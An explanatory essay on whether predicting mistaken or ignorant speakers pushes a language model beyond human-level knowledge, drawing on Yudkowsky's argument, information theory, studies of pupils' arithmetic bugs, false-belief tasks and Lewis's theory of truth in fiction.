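# Whether Predicting an Ignorant or Mistaken Character Takes Knowledge That the Training Text Lacks

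## The claim that predicting a mistaken speaker takes more than human knowledge, and the reply to it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, until it is good at predicting what comes next in any passage. Much of that writing records people who are ignorant or wrong, such as students failing exam questions, heroes of novels trusting the murderer, and forum users explaining the tides incorrectly. On one view, predicting these people well takes more knowledge than they had, so training on human text pushes a model past the level of the humans in it. On a rival view, the extra knowledge is already in the text, because somebody else noticed the mistake and wrote about it, so the model doesn't have to discover anything.

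### How prediction works, and who is predicting whom

Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the text so far (the context), the model spreads probability over every possible next token. Training then applies a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is in bits. It is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4, four for 1/16, and zero if the model was certain of the right token.

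Suppose a quiz contestant is asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the transcript shows the answer "Sydney". A model that had put 1/2 on each city has a loss of one bit. A model that had put 15/16 on Canberra and 1/16 on Sydney has a loss of four bits, even though it favoured the correct city, because the loss depends only on the probability it gave to what the contestant said. If half of all such contestants say Sydney and half say Canberra, the even split averages one bit over many transcripts, while putting 15/16 on either city and 1/16 on the other averages about 2.05 bits. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a theoretical paper on next-token prediction, states more generally that, given enough data, an expressive enough network and effective optimisation, the model's probabilities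 should converge on the true probability of each token in each context.

This example involves a *predictor*, which is the trained model, and a *character*, the real or invented person whose words the model is predicting. The contestant has a false belief about Australia. A good predictor has an accurate estimate of the contestant, and it can also contain the fact about Canberra. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes the same difference between predictor and character in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 would complete a question-and-answer text with the claim that humans use 10% of their brains. *Truthful AI* attributes this to the model being good at its training task, since plenty of people write such things. The difference also affects admissions of ignorance. People write "I don't know" when they lack an answer, so a model trained on their text learns to put the phrase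 where they would, whether or not it could have supplied the answer.

A model's output in a character's voice is therefore weak evidence of how much the model knows.

### Yudkowsky's argument from error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, built an argument on this gap in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). In the comments, he describes the opponent he had in mind as someone who reasons that developers are only training AIs to imitate human text, that this process cannot make them smarter than the text, and that a system learning to imitate humans would have no use for abilities that humans lack.

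He argues that making an error takes no skill, but predicting which error you will make takes detailed knowledge of you. Since developers train models on the prediction task, he says "imitate" is the wrong word for what the models are trained to do. He then supposes that the predictor is an actress playing you on stage, who works out which mistakes you would make and performs them. If she gets them right, the audience sees someone exactly as error-prone as you are, but would be wrong to conclude that the actress is. From this and similar cases, he concludes that no law limits the intelligence a predictor needs to that of the thing it predicts.

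Another of Yudkowsky's cases involves no factual knowledge. Somebody asks you for made-up words, and you effortlessly produce a string of nonsense ending in "mongo". Now imagine a mind that hears all but the last word, has perhaps read your whole social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its log loss is about 2.3 bits on a word that almost any other forecaster would have considered nearly impossible. (Yudkowsky says that existing models were not at this level.) The case shows that the actress may need two different kinds of knowledge, one about the speaker and one about the subject the speaker is wrong about. The "mongo" forecaster needs only the first kind, because there is no fact about mongo to be wrong about. Predicting a mistake also requires knowing the truth of the matter, but only under a condition described in the next section.

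Yudkowsky's claim is about what training rewards. He grants that GPT-4, then the strongest model, was still less capable than a human in many ways, and he does not say that training must produce a superhuman predictor. In one bolder sentence of the essay, he writes that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the comparison makes little sense, since human brains also work at an open-ended prediction task, anticipating what they will sense. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that the text-prediction task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

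The argument also covers only the prediction stage of training. Developers now follow it with further training, including on human ratings and on text that other models wrote. For this reason, one reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said the question about pure prediction was academic by 2024, though still worth practising on before harder questions.

### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can accept the actress and deny that she had to find anything out for herself. Set out as premises, the reply runs:

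1. Whatever truth the mistaken character lacks, somebody else knows it.
2. That somebody wrote it down, and the writing is in the corpus (all the text on which the developers trained the model).
3. The written material is enough to predict the character as well as anyone could.
4. So the predictor need not pass the human level.

A predictor can use knowledge that a mistaken character lacks without knowing more than people in general. In a novel, for example, the narrator might reveal that a letter is a forgery two pages before the unsuspecting hero acts on it. The predictor needs to know about the forgery to make sense of what follows, but the novelist has already stated it in the text. When the narrator is silent, readers' expectations can also help, because a corpus full of detective stories and discussions of them contains a great deal about who usually turns out to be lying. And where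 a schoolboy gets a date wrong in an essay, an encyclopedia elsewhere in the corpus has the right one.

The reply has no standard published statement in exactly this form, and similar arguments appear mostly in works that set out to refute them. The closest is in a LessWrong forum post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.* The post responds to a suggestion, made in conversation, that models could not exceed human knowledge because humans wrote the text. On this view, a future model "can just model the humans" who do the writing, and so has no incentive to learn what they do not know. For instance, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it will not appear in the text and the model does not need to know it. The post rejects this argument because human typists are only the last step in producing the text. The internet may hold many games played by Stockfish, a chess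 program, and a model that predicted those moves as well as possible would have to play at Stockfish's level, no matter who uploaded them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) rejects the suggestion that training an AI to imitate people would at least cap it at human level, because developers train on nearly all sources of written text rather than on a single human. In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Reeves (2026) disputes what he calls a common argument, that the smartest human authors set the ceiling for next-token predictors. His counterexample is a doctor's notes on a disease nobody understands, which the later section on case notes and measurements covers.

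The Stockfish and unknown-disease examples are objections to premise 1, because in both the next word depends on something no person knows. The remark about many sources is an objection to the conclusion, not the premises. Even if every fact came from some human writer, a model that held all of them would still be unlike any human writer.

One work, *I Predict Therefore I Am*, independently holds a view close to the reply. An appendix argues that language models mimic people's picture of the world, which is itself a heavily compressed abstraction of the world. It cites an estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. The appendix does not infer a limit on what models can learn, but a sceptic could argue that whatever people never took in will mostly be missing from what they write. That inference is weakened by the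 fact that people also write down things they have not understood, as when a nurse records a patient's temperature without knowing what causes the fever.

### Four ways a truth can stand to the corpus

Whether premises 1 and 2 hold depends on where the missing truth is, and there are four possibilities.

A truth is *stated* if somebody wrote it down in the corpus. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use the example of a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace that stops just before naming it. Many readers never learned that it was Tupelo, or have forgotten. The fact is very likely in a model's training text, in Wikipedia if nowhere else, and models forget little of that text. By Oh and Linzen's figures, a typical English-speaking child has been exposed to at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, while the training text of Llama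 3, a model from Meta, contains up to 15 trillion.

A truth is *derivable* if nobody wrote it down but it follows by reasoning from things that people did write. Suppose Ann and Ben share a £12 lunch of a coffee, a cake and a sandwich. Ann posts online the total and the price of the coffee, £3, and Ben posts the total and the price of the cake, £4. Neither can tell from their own information what the sandwich cost, but anyone who reads both posts can work out that it was £5. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, proves an algebraic version of this, in which two people each learn part of a sum and a computer trained on both sets of answers can solve a question that neither could solve alone. Some derivable truths take far more work to derive than others. Finding the price of the sandwich takes one line of arithmetic, while finding the prime factors of a very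 long number can take an enormous amount of computation, even though the number fully determines them.

A truth is *patterned* if it is present only as an unnoticed regularity in records. For example, a bus company's logs might contain enough data to work out that the number 12 runs late on the first Monday of every month, though nobody has noticed. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical observations containing a cycle that no astronomer has spotted. If someone asks this model where Venus will be on June 16th, it should answer as an astronomer of the day would, errors included. If it has to complete a record beginning "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should give the position that fits the cycle. The first prompt calls for a person with a theory and the second for a person reading an instrument, so the same model could look ignorant on the first and better informed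 than any astronomer on the second.

A truth is *absent* if no one could recover it from the corpus. For example, if you tossed a coin this morning and no one recorded how it landed, the result is absent. The pandemic genome is probably absent too.

The reply works best for stated truths. Derivable and patterned truths challenge premise 1, since nobody may have drawn the conclusion or seen the regularity. An absent truth can make premise 1 false if nobody knew it, or premise 2 false if somebody knew it but never wrote it down. A truth's label depends on the corpus. The structure of DNA is absent from a corpus that ends in 1900, or at best derivable from it, but it is stated in one that ends in 2000.

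### Which human level?

The phrase "the human level" in the reply's conclusion could mean the knowledge of the character, of the author who invented the character and knows how the story ends, of the person who knows the subject best, or of everyone combined.

People's skill at guessing the next token is a poor measure of human knowledge. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people with an hour or two of practice did worse than even GPT-2-small, a tiny model by later standards, but few would infer that GPT-2-small knew more than they did. People can write coherently by finding one reasonable continuation, but predicting well requires weighing all the plausible ones, which they have little training in.

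Cunningham distinguishes four standards that a machine's knowledge of the world might meet. Suppose three walkers estimate the heights of two hills that are both 100 metres high. Ann says 100 and 130, Ben says 130 and 100, and Cal says 76 for both.

| Standard | The machine's error is no larger than | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the error of people on average | 18 m |
| Medium | the error of people's averaged answer | 2 m |
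| Strong | the error of the best single person | 15 m |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever did best on each question | 0 m |

(Cunningham squares the errors, which doesn't change the order here.) The medium standard is harder to meet than the strong one here because Cal's low guesses cancel the others' high ones. If Cal had said 150 for both hills, the averaged answer would have been off by about 27 metres, and Ann alone would have beaten it. So neither standard is always harder than the other. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the first three standards by averaging out noise and combining people who know different things. To beat the best answer on every question, a model would have to interpolate between people's answers, start from better assumptions than theirs, or exploit knowledge that people use but can't put into words.

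The reply can be true or false of the same predictor, depending on whether we compare the predictor with the speaker or with people in general. A model that predicts the contestant's answer, "Sydney", and also contains the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia has more information about this question than the contestant, but no more than people who know the capital.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on "transcendence", its term for a model's scoring better than the best of the sources it learned from. The researchers invented a world of fictional facts and created simulated experts who each had a fixed share of the facts right and made independent mistakes about the rest. They then trained a small model, GPT-2, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed over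 80% of them correctly, provided the researchers took its single most probable answer each time. When they sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, it was right about as often as one expert. On a typical fact, some twenty experts agree on the truth while the other eighty scatter over different errors, so a model that has learned the frequencies gives the truth more probability than any one mistake but still gives most of its probability to mistakes. As the sceptic says, all the facts the model got right were stated in its training text. The model is far above human level by the strong standard but still below it by the super-strong standard, since for nearly every fact at least one expert had it right.

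The lunch bill separates the two highest levels. A model that has learned from both posts and can subtract gives the exact price of the sandwich, which Ann and Ben can only guess. If they are the only people in the comparison, the model beats even the super-strong standard, though it has used only what they wrote. A sceptic who takes "human level" to mean everything that people's writings jointly imply can count this as support for the reply, while an opponent who takes it to mean the best answer any person could have given will count it as a refutation.

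## When knowing the truth helps to predict a mistake

A predictor can learn how often quiz contestants say "Sydney" without learning which answer the quizmaster accepts. Knowing the right answer helps the predictor when the truth varies from text to text and what people say varies with it.

### The condition

Suppose a character in a text is about to speak on some question. Let W be the truth, E the character's evidence about it, Y the words he is about to say, and C the context. Suppose also that two predictors of Y both make the best possible use of C, and one of them is also given W. The predictive value of W is the difference between their average log losses.

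Information theorists call this difference the conditional mutual information between the words and the truth, given the context:

I(Y;W|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,W)

Here H(Y|C) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach with the context alone, and H(Y|C,W) is the lowest when it also has the truth. The mathematical paper *On Experiments* (2025) derives the simpler version without a context, in which an observation lowers log loss by the mutual information between the observation and what is being predicted.

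The difference can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore W. It is zero if the context already reveals the truth, since both predictors then have it, or if the character's words don't vary with the truth. It is also zero if the context fixes the character's evidence and the truth can affect his words only through that evidence, because knowing the facts he has missed then doesn't help predict what he says.

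### A ship's hold

A ship's hold is equally likely to be dry or flooded, and the captain asks the mate which it is. Suppose the mate has not looked, but he is an optimist and says "dry" 90% of the time whatever the state of the hold. A predictor that puts 90% on "dry" has an average loss of 0.469 bits. Giving the predictor the fact that the hold is flooded saves 0 bits, because the mate is still 90% likely to say "dry".

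Now suppose the mate glanced in through the hatch. He says "dry" 90% of the time when the hold is dry and 60% of the time when it is flooded. A predictor without information about the hold's state should assign "dry" a probability of 75%, for an average loss of 0.811 bits. A predictor with that information should assign it 90% when the hold is dry and 60% when it is flooded. Its loss averages 0.469 bits for dry holds and 0.971 for flooded ones, or 0.720 overall, so this information reduces the average loss by 0.091 bits.

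We can suppose that in a flooded hold, the mate's lantern shows him the water half the time. If he sees no water, he says "dry" 90% of the time. If he does see water, he still says "dry" 30% of the time, having persuaded himself that it was a shadow. These average to the 60% for flooded holds. If we have already read in the text that he saw no water, there is still a one-in-three chance that the hold is flooded. But knowing whether it is flooded again doesn't help us predict his answer, because he has seen exactly what he would have seen in a dry hold and says "dry" 90% of the time either way.

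In this example, knowing what the mate saw saves 0.239 bits on average, while knowing the true state of the hold saves 0.091. If the truth affects the words only through the evidence, then on average knowing the truth can't help predict the words more than knowing the evidence does. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which *On Experiments* also recovers.

The same theorem also implies that knowing the truth can't improve a prediction by more than the amount of information that the character's evidence carries about the truth, which is 0.311 bits for the mate's glance. This limit matters for the argument about superhuman knowledge, because if nobody had any evidence of a fact, however indirect, and the fact didn't affect what people wrote in any other way, then knowing it can't help to predict what they wrote. But the evidence may be something the writer doesn't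 understand, such as a measurement that drifts as an unrecognised disease advances.

How much the truth helps also depends on how we score predictions. If we scored a predictor only on whether its most likely word came next, knowing the truth about the hold would not help even with the mate who glanced in, because "dry" is the better guess in both cases. Log loss depends on the probabilities themselves, so the shift from 90% to 60% affects the score. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to prefer log loss. It requires that merging outcomes whose difference is unrelated to the extra information (such as "dry" and "bone dry") should never make that information look more useful. It proves that, with three or more possible outcomes, the benefit must then be the mutual information, up to a constant factor,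 which is the benefit that log loss gives. If the predictor already has other information, such as the context, the benefit is the conditional mutual information.

### Ignorance and error

If a character is purely ignorant, meaning that he has no evidence on a question and his words don't vary with the answer, a predictor that doesn't know the answer can predict him as well as one that does.

A predictor that lacks the truth, as the mate does, even has an advantage, because the truth can't distort its prediction of what he says. Suppose a predictor has the information that the hold is flooded, and this lowers its probability for "dry" from 90% to 70%, although the mate has not looked. Its average loss rises from 0.469 to 0.637 bits. Training penalises this error, so a predictor that has the truth must also learn when to leave it out. On ignorant characters, it can at best match a predictor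 that lacks the truth.

This means that a good deal of human text does not support Yudkowsky's argument. People who write about subjects they know nothing about may be hard to predict for other reasons, but learning the facts they lacked would not help a model predict what they wrote.

The condition concerns correlation, so the truth can help predict a speaker's words even when it has no influence on them. Suppose half of all ships are old, and 80% of old ships and 20% of new ones have flooded holds. Mates on old ships are gloomier and say "dry" 80% of the time, while mates on new ships always say it. No mate has looked in the hold. Knowing whether the hold is flooded still reduces the average log loss in predicting the mate's answer by about 0.03 bits, because a flooded hold suggests an old ship and therefore a gloomy mate. This benefit disappears if the text gives the ship's age. In fiction,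 the truth can also influence what a mistaken mate says, because the novelist who chooses the mate's words may know that the hold is flooded.

Unlike ignorance, some mistakes depend on the truth. People who guess the weight of a marrow at a village fair are nearly always wrong, but they guess higher for heavier marrows, so knowing the weight helps to predict their guesses. A visitor who says "five pounds" every year without looking at the marrow is wrong about as often, but knowing the weight doesn't help to predict his guess. A chess player's blunders may also depend on the right move, because some right moves are harder to see than others.

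How often a speaker is wrong is therefore a poor guide to whether knowing the truth helps to predict what they will say. In the extreme case, a ship's mate who inspects the hold carefully and always lies about it is always wrong, but knowing what is in the hold still helps to predict his report because it rules out the true answer.

| What the text reveals about the mate | How often he is right | Loss without the truth | Loss with the truth | Saving |
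|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has not looked | 50% | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| He glanced in, but the text omits what he saw | 65% | 0.811 bits | 0.720 bits | 0.091 bits |
| He glanced in and saw no water | 63% | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| He inspected the hold and always lies | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The liar is never right, and the truth predicts him perfectly.

### Pupils who follow the wrong rule

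Many mistakes come from a faulty method rather than missing evidence. A pupil who hasn't grasped borrowing may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. Given 52 − 37, he takes 3 from 5 and 2 from 7 and writes 25. The right answer is 15, but a predictor that has identified his rule can apply it and get 25 without calculating 15.

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied such rules, which they called bugs, in the 1970s. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) reports that pupils are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. When a column added up to ten or more, one pupil wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the units digit, so he worked out 2975 + 1828 as 3191 instead of 4803. He made the same mistake in multiplication. His teacher spent much of a school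 year believing that his arithmetic was random. The teacher could tell from the right answers that the pupil was wrong, but couldn't use them to predict what he would write next.

To diagnose pupils like him, the researchers built a computer model that splits a skill such as subtraction into smaller procedures, like borrowing or recalling that 9 − 4 is 5. The model includes an average of two or three faulty versions of each procedure. When a faulty version replaces the correct one, the model gives the same answers as a pupil with that bug. For 15300 − 9522, which is 5778, the researchers list more than twenty answers that simple bugs can produce. A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 14222.

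Brown and Burton published further work on these bugs in 1978, and by 1980 the group had analysed thousands of pupils' tests. In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and VanLehn held that diagnosing a pupil's bug means predicting both which problems he will get wrong and the digits of his wrong answers. They found that nearly all systematic errors came from small departures from the correct procedure. Predicting these pupils' answers therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it does require knowing much of the right method, because the pupils use most of it too. Where no column needs borrowing, as in 57 − 32, the faulty rule gives the right answer.

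In a sum such as "52 − 37", the problem determines the answer, so a predictor with unlimited ability to calculate can work out the truth from the context. I(Y;W|C) is therefore zero whatever the pupil does. For truths that can be derived like this, the useful comparison is between a predictor that does the calculation and one that doesn't.

As long as the pupil always follows his faulty rule, the calculation is worth nothing. But suppose he has begun to learn borrowing and now gets 52 − 37 right one time in five, using his old rule otherwise. A predictor that can do both calculations puts 80% on 25 and 20% on 15, and its average loss is 0.72 bits. A predictor that has only the faulty rule also puts 80% on 25, but it has to spread the other 20% over all the answers that seem possible. If there are ten of them, its average loss is 1.39 bits. The correct answer has become worth about two thirds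 of a bit, because the pupil sometimes writes it. (A language model that plays a weaker pupil has to get this mixture right too, without putting too much weight on 15.)

Whether the right answer helps to predict a mistake also depends on what else is in the context. Suppose ink covers a worksheet and only the answer key is legible. It gives 15 and notes that the problem needed borrowing. For a two-digit problem of this sort, the smaller-from-larger rule always raises the tens digit of the right answer by one and replaces the units digit with ten minus itself, so 15 becomes 25 and 28 becomes 32. A reader who can't see the problem can therefore work out the exact mistake from the right answer. If the problem is visible, the right answer adds nothing, because applying the rule to the problem already gives the mistake.

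### Working out who is speaking

In these examples we knew the pupil's rule and the mate's habits. A predictor usually has to infer such rules and habits from the text, which is a separate task from learning facts about holds or sums.

Brown and Burton's group turned the task into a game called BUGGY, in which a program plays a pupil with a hidden bug. Teachers set it problems and study its answers. When they think they have found the bug, they must answer five new problems exactly as the pupil would. This is very close to the task a language model is trained on.

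In one session that Brown and colleagues describe, the program began with 17 + 5 = 13. After a few more sums, the team of teachers decided that when a column came to more than nine, the pupil added the two digits of the total together. On this theory, 7 + 5 makes 12, and 1 + 2 makes the 3 in 13. By the same rule, 21 + 39 would come to 51, but the program answered 15. It later answered 21 for 51 + 1707. Both answers, and the original 13, fit a pupil who adds up every digit in the problem. Everyone on the team presumably knew that 17 + 5 is 22, but this didn't help them choose between the two rules. To do that, they needed test problems on which the rules give different answers.

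The rule may also change. Brown and VanLehn propose that bugs arise when a pupil reaches a step he can't carry out, such as taking one from zero, and improvises a way past it. If he remembers the improvisation only until the end of the test, he may have a different bug a few days later. He may even switch between bugs during a single test. The theory predicts that these bugs will all be ways around the same obstacle, so a predictor that has found the obstacle has only a few possibilities to consider. In 1980 the only evidence for this prediction was anecdotes and a few tests that the researchers had examined by hand. The theory's account of how bugs arise generated 21 bugs that pupils had shown, ten that nobody had yet seen, and one that the researchers considered too absurd ever to occur.

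In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that working out who is talking, in enough detail to expect a word like "mongo", takes harder thinking than saying the word.

Knowledge of the speaker can also make knowledge of the world more useful. Suppose half of all mates have glanced into the hold and half haven't, and the text doesn't show which kind this one is. Knowing the state of the hold saves 0.029 bits, and so does knowing whether the mate looked. Knowing both saves 0.075 bits, more than the two savings combined. The truth helps only in predicting the mates who looked, and a predictor that can identify them can use it for them and ignore it for the rest. So facts may become more useful to a model as it gets better at reading people.

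### Predicting a coin can take more memory than tossing it

Predicting something can take more memory than generating it, even when there is no fact for anyone to be ignorant of. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) introduce the problem by asking whether a fox needs more memory to predict a fleeing mouse's path than the mouse needs to generate it. They answer the question for random sequences of two symbols in which the chances for each symbol depend only on the one before.

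Their simplest example is a coin that is slightly more likely than not to repeat its last result. If each toss matches the one before it with probability 55%, heads has a 55% chance after heads and a 45% chance after tails, so you have to know the last toss to give the right probabilities for the next one. Heads and tails are equally common overall, so remembering which came last takes one bit.

A machine that only has to produce such a sequence needs less memory. After each toss, it randomly selects how to produce the next result. Nine times in ten it will toss a fair coin, and one time in ten it will copy the last result. A fair coin repeats the last result half the time, so the total chance of a repeat is 45% plus 10%, or the required 55%. The machine has to store "heads next" or "tails next" only when it will copy, so its memory is in the same state 90% of the time. On average, it holds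 0.57 bits.

This design comes from earlier work by Löhr, and Ruebeck and colleagues show that another design needs less memory. Their best machine usually tosses a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, but after a tail it has a two-in-eleven chance of producing another tail without tossing. It needs only 0.44 bits of memory. If the chance of a result repeating falls from 55% to 50.1%, the machine needs only about 0.02 bits, while prediction still takes a full bit.

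The fox can't use the machine's trick because it can't see whether the machine is copying. Someone who sees two heads in a row can't tell whether the machine copied the first or tossed a fair coin that happened to match. The machine can discard the last result when the next step won't use it, but an observer can't tell when that is and has to keep it every time. Exact prediction never takes less memory than the best generator, because a machine that holds the right probabilities for the next symbol can always draw from them.

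The example is a limited guide to language models. For this family of sequences, the extra memory is never more than one bit, even when the ratio is large, and it improves prediction very little. Remembering the last toss lowers the average loss from 1 bit to 0.993 bits when the coin repeats 55% of the time, and by about three millionths of a bit when it repeats 50.1% of the time. A predictor with limited memory would do better to use it on something else. Human speech is also very unlike a coin with one symbol of memory, and the result doesn't show how much more memory it takes to predict a person than to be one.

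But it does show that extra work in prediction need not come from a missing truth. You could print the coin's rule at the top of the page, and exact prediction would still take more memory than production. The sceptic's first two premises, that somebody knows whatever the character lacks and that somebody wrote it down, don't apply to this extra work. Even if the corpus contained every fact a character lacks, a predictor might still have to do more work to predict his words than he did to produce them.

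## Stories in which the reader knows more than the character

Fiction often uses dramatic irony, in which the audience knows something a character does not. Predicting such a story requires keeping track of both what is true and what the character believes. But the author normally knows the truth when writing the scene, and has usually put it on the page before the character makes a mistake, so these stories are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than they first appear.

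### A book moves from a box to a basket

Psychologists use a very short story of this kind, called the false-belief task, to test whether someone can follow another person's mistake. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, trace the standard version to Wimmer and Perner (1983). In one of their own stories, Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read more, and the final sentence breaks off at "Sean goes to get the book from the".

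The next word should be "box". To predict it, you have to work out that Sean left the book in the box, that he was out of the room when Anna moved it, and that nobody has told him since. Knowing the truth adds nothing once the context gives the character's evidence, so the prediction would be the same if you deleted the sentence about Anna.

The real location helps to predict what the narrator says afterwards, and the narrator has already stated that location. A predictor that didn't account for Anna's move will predict that Sean opens the box and starts reading, while one that did will predict that he finds the box empty.

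The book's true location can also distort a prediction of where Sean will look, as the truth could with the mate who had not looked in the hold. But the predictor can't simply ignore Anna's move, because Trott and colleagues also wrote a version in which Sean watches her move the book, and the right word is then "basket". The predictor has to keep track of who was in the room at each point, but every fact it needs is on the page.

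GPT-3 favoured the right location 74.5% of the time on this task, against 82.7% for people who had passed an attention check. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the effect of the wording is still useful to know. GPT-3 leaned towards the place where Sean had left the book when the last sentence began "Sean thinks the book is in the", and towards the real location when it began "Sean goes to get the book from the". Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from the statistics of language that a phrase like "Sean thinks" often introduces a false belief. If so, human writers have supplied even the signal that somebody is about to be wrong.

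### Romeo in the tomb

In the last act of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in her family's tomb, believes she is dead, and drinks poison. The audience knows she is asleep.

Most of what the reader knows and the character doesn't comes from earlier scenes. In Act 4 of *Romeo and Juliet*, Friar Laurence gives Juliet a potion that will make her seem dead for forty-two hours, and says he will write to Romeo about the plan. She then drinks it on stage. In Act 5, Romeo's servant tells him she is dead, and in the next scene another friar explains that he couldn't deliver the letter. If a predictor has the play so far in its context when Romeo enters the tomb, that context includes both the fact that Juliet is alive and the reason Romeo doesn't know it.

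In the prologue, a speaker outside the action also tells the audience that the two lovers will take their own lives. A novelist can do the same in the middle of a scene with an aside such as "He did not notice that someone had already opened the letter."

The third source is the genre. A playgoer who missed the prologue would still know that the play was a tragedy and that important letters in tragedies tend not to arrive. This rule isn't written in the play, but playgoers learn it from other plays, and a model can learn it from the plays in its corpus and from the many things people have written about them.

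Romeo's speech in the tomb also shows that a mistaken character's words can depend on a truth he doesn't know. He remarks that Juliet's lips and cheeks are still crimson, and takes this to mean that death has not yet spoiled her beauty. But the friar had said that her colour would fade while she slept, so its return suggests that she is about to wake. If a predictor had only the tomb scene up to this point, learning that Juliet is alive would help it to predict these lines, because Shakespeare wrote them knowing that she was. Being told this wouldn't help a predictor that had the whole play, since the play already includes that information.

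### Truths that the author did not know

In all these examples, the truth is in the context or in what other people have written. An opponent of the sceptical reply might look for a story containing a truth that its author and first readers didn't know. Philosophers have long asked whether stories can contain such truths, and David Lewis gave the best-known answer.

In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) offered two definitions of truth in a story. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been, and consider only the worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. On the first definition, a claim is true in the story if it is true in those of these worlds that differ least from ours. On the second, it is true in the story if it is true in those that differ least from the world as the community that produced the story believed it to be. On either definition,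 it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes has a liver, without any story needing to mention it, because people have livers and the Victorians knew it.

Lewis's two definitions can disagree when the Victorians were wrong. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim after climbing a bell rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains that the snake is a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and couldn't have climbed the rope. On Lewis's first definition, vipers in the story are like real vipers, so Holmes was wrong, and the snake reached the victim some other way or not at all. On the second, Holmes may well have been right if people at the time believed that such snakes could climb ropes. Lewis noted that the story "never quite says" that Holmes was right.

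On the first definition, a story can contain a truth that goes beyond its text and the beliefs of its author and readers. This doesn't help the opponent much, because the task is to predict the words on the page, which Arthur Conan Doyle chose. Presumably he thought that the snake could climb. Once we know what he thought, knowing the anatomy of vipers doesn't further help us predict what Holmes will say. A predictor that used detailed information about snakes without accounting for who was writing might even give the actual solution too little probability.

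Knowing the viper's anatomy helps to predict a different text, such as a snake expert's comments on the story. But the expert knows about vipers and is writing that knowledge down, as the sceptic says.

The one exception is a story that includes real details its author didn't understand. Conan Doyle was a doctor, and a doctor who writes fiction might copy a real patient's symptoms into a story without knowing what caused them. A fact about the disease could then help to predict the story, even though the author didn't know that fact. The extra information comes from the patient and doesn't depend on Lewis's definitions.

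Philosophers also dispute whether stories contain as many hidden truths as the first definition implies. A closely related rule, the Reality Principle, counts something as true in a story if it would have been true had the story's basic facts been real. *Fictional truth*, a chapter that defends the principle, quotes the philosopher Stacie Friend as saying that the principle is widely thought to fail as a universal rule. If it does fail, fiction contains fewer truths that nobody knew, and the opponent has fewer to cite.

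Lewis later added that readers combine what they learn from different stories. His example in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) is a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire in his own tale even if readers get the fire-breathing mostly from other tales about dragons. Readers couldn't learn this from real animals and may not be able to learn it from Scrulch's tale alone. But people wrote the other tales too, so a model can learn it from the corpus.

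Authors also make mistakes about their own stories. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a single war wound, but put it in his shoulder in one story and his leg in another. Lewis says that each location is true in the stories, but that it is not true in them that he was wounded in both places. A predictor that had read about the shoulder and relied on it would have a high loss when it reached the leg. The stories give the wound no consistent location, so the predictor would have done better to know that Conan Doyle might forget such details.

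Lewis describes one way a story can take readers beyond what they already believed. People who have lived for a while may have plenty of evidence for a general truth about life but never have put it into words. A novel in which it is plainly true can lead them to ask whether it is also true outside the novel, and they may see at once that it is. Lewis calls this a discovery by the author. If he is right, the corpus contains some previously unstated truths because a novelist noticed them, and a model that learns them from the novel is relying on the novelist's discovery.

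### A liar whom nobody corrects

A harder example for the sceptic is a story whose narrator lies or is deluded and is never corrected. The correct version is then missing from the story and may be missing from the rest of the corpus too.

Lewis discusses an Australian song in which the singer plays a stockman called Ugly Dave. Dave boasts about his riding, whipping, branding and shearing, and finally calls himself "duke of every blasted thing". Lewis says that in this fiction Dave is lying, although the singer never says so. To get this result from his theory, he considers the closest possible worlds in which the storyteller really does what the singer pretends to do, which is to tell boastful lies. He admits that he can't explain how pretending to be someone who is pretending differs from pretending to be someone who is telling the truth.

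A listener can recognise the lies without a theory, because the boasts get steadily bigger, few people are the best at everything, and comic songs often feature braggarts. A predictor that has learned these patterns from other texts will predict a still bigger boast, while one that treats Dave's claims as true may predict a sober account of his career. Knowing how well Dave can really shear a sheep would not improve either prediction, and there may be no such fact to know, since the songwriter may never have decided.

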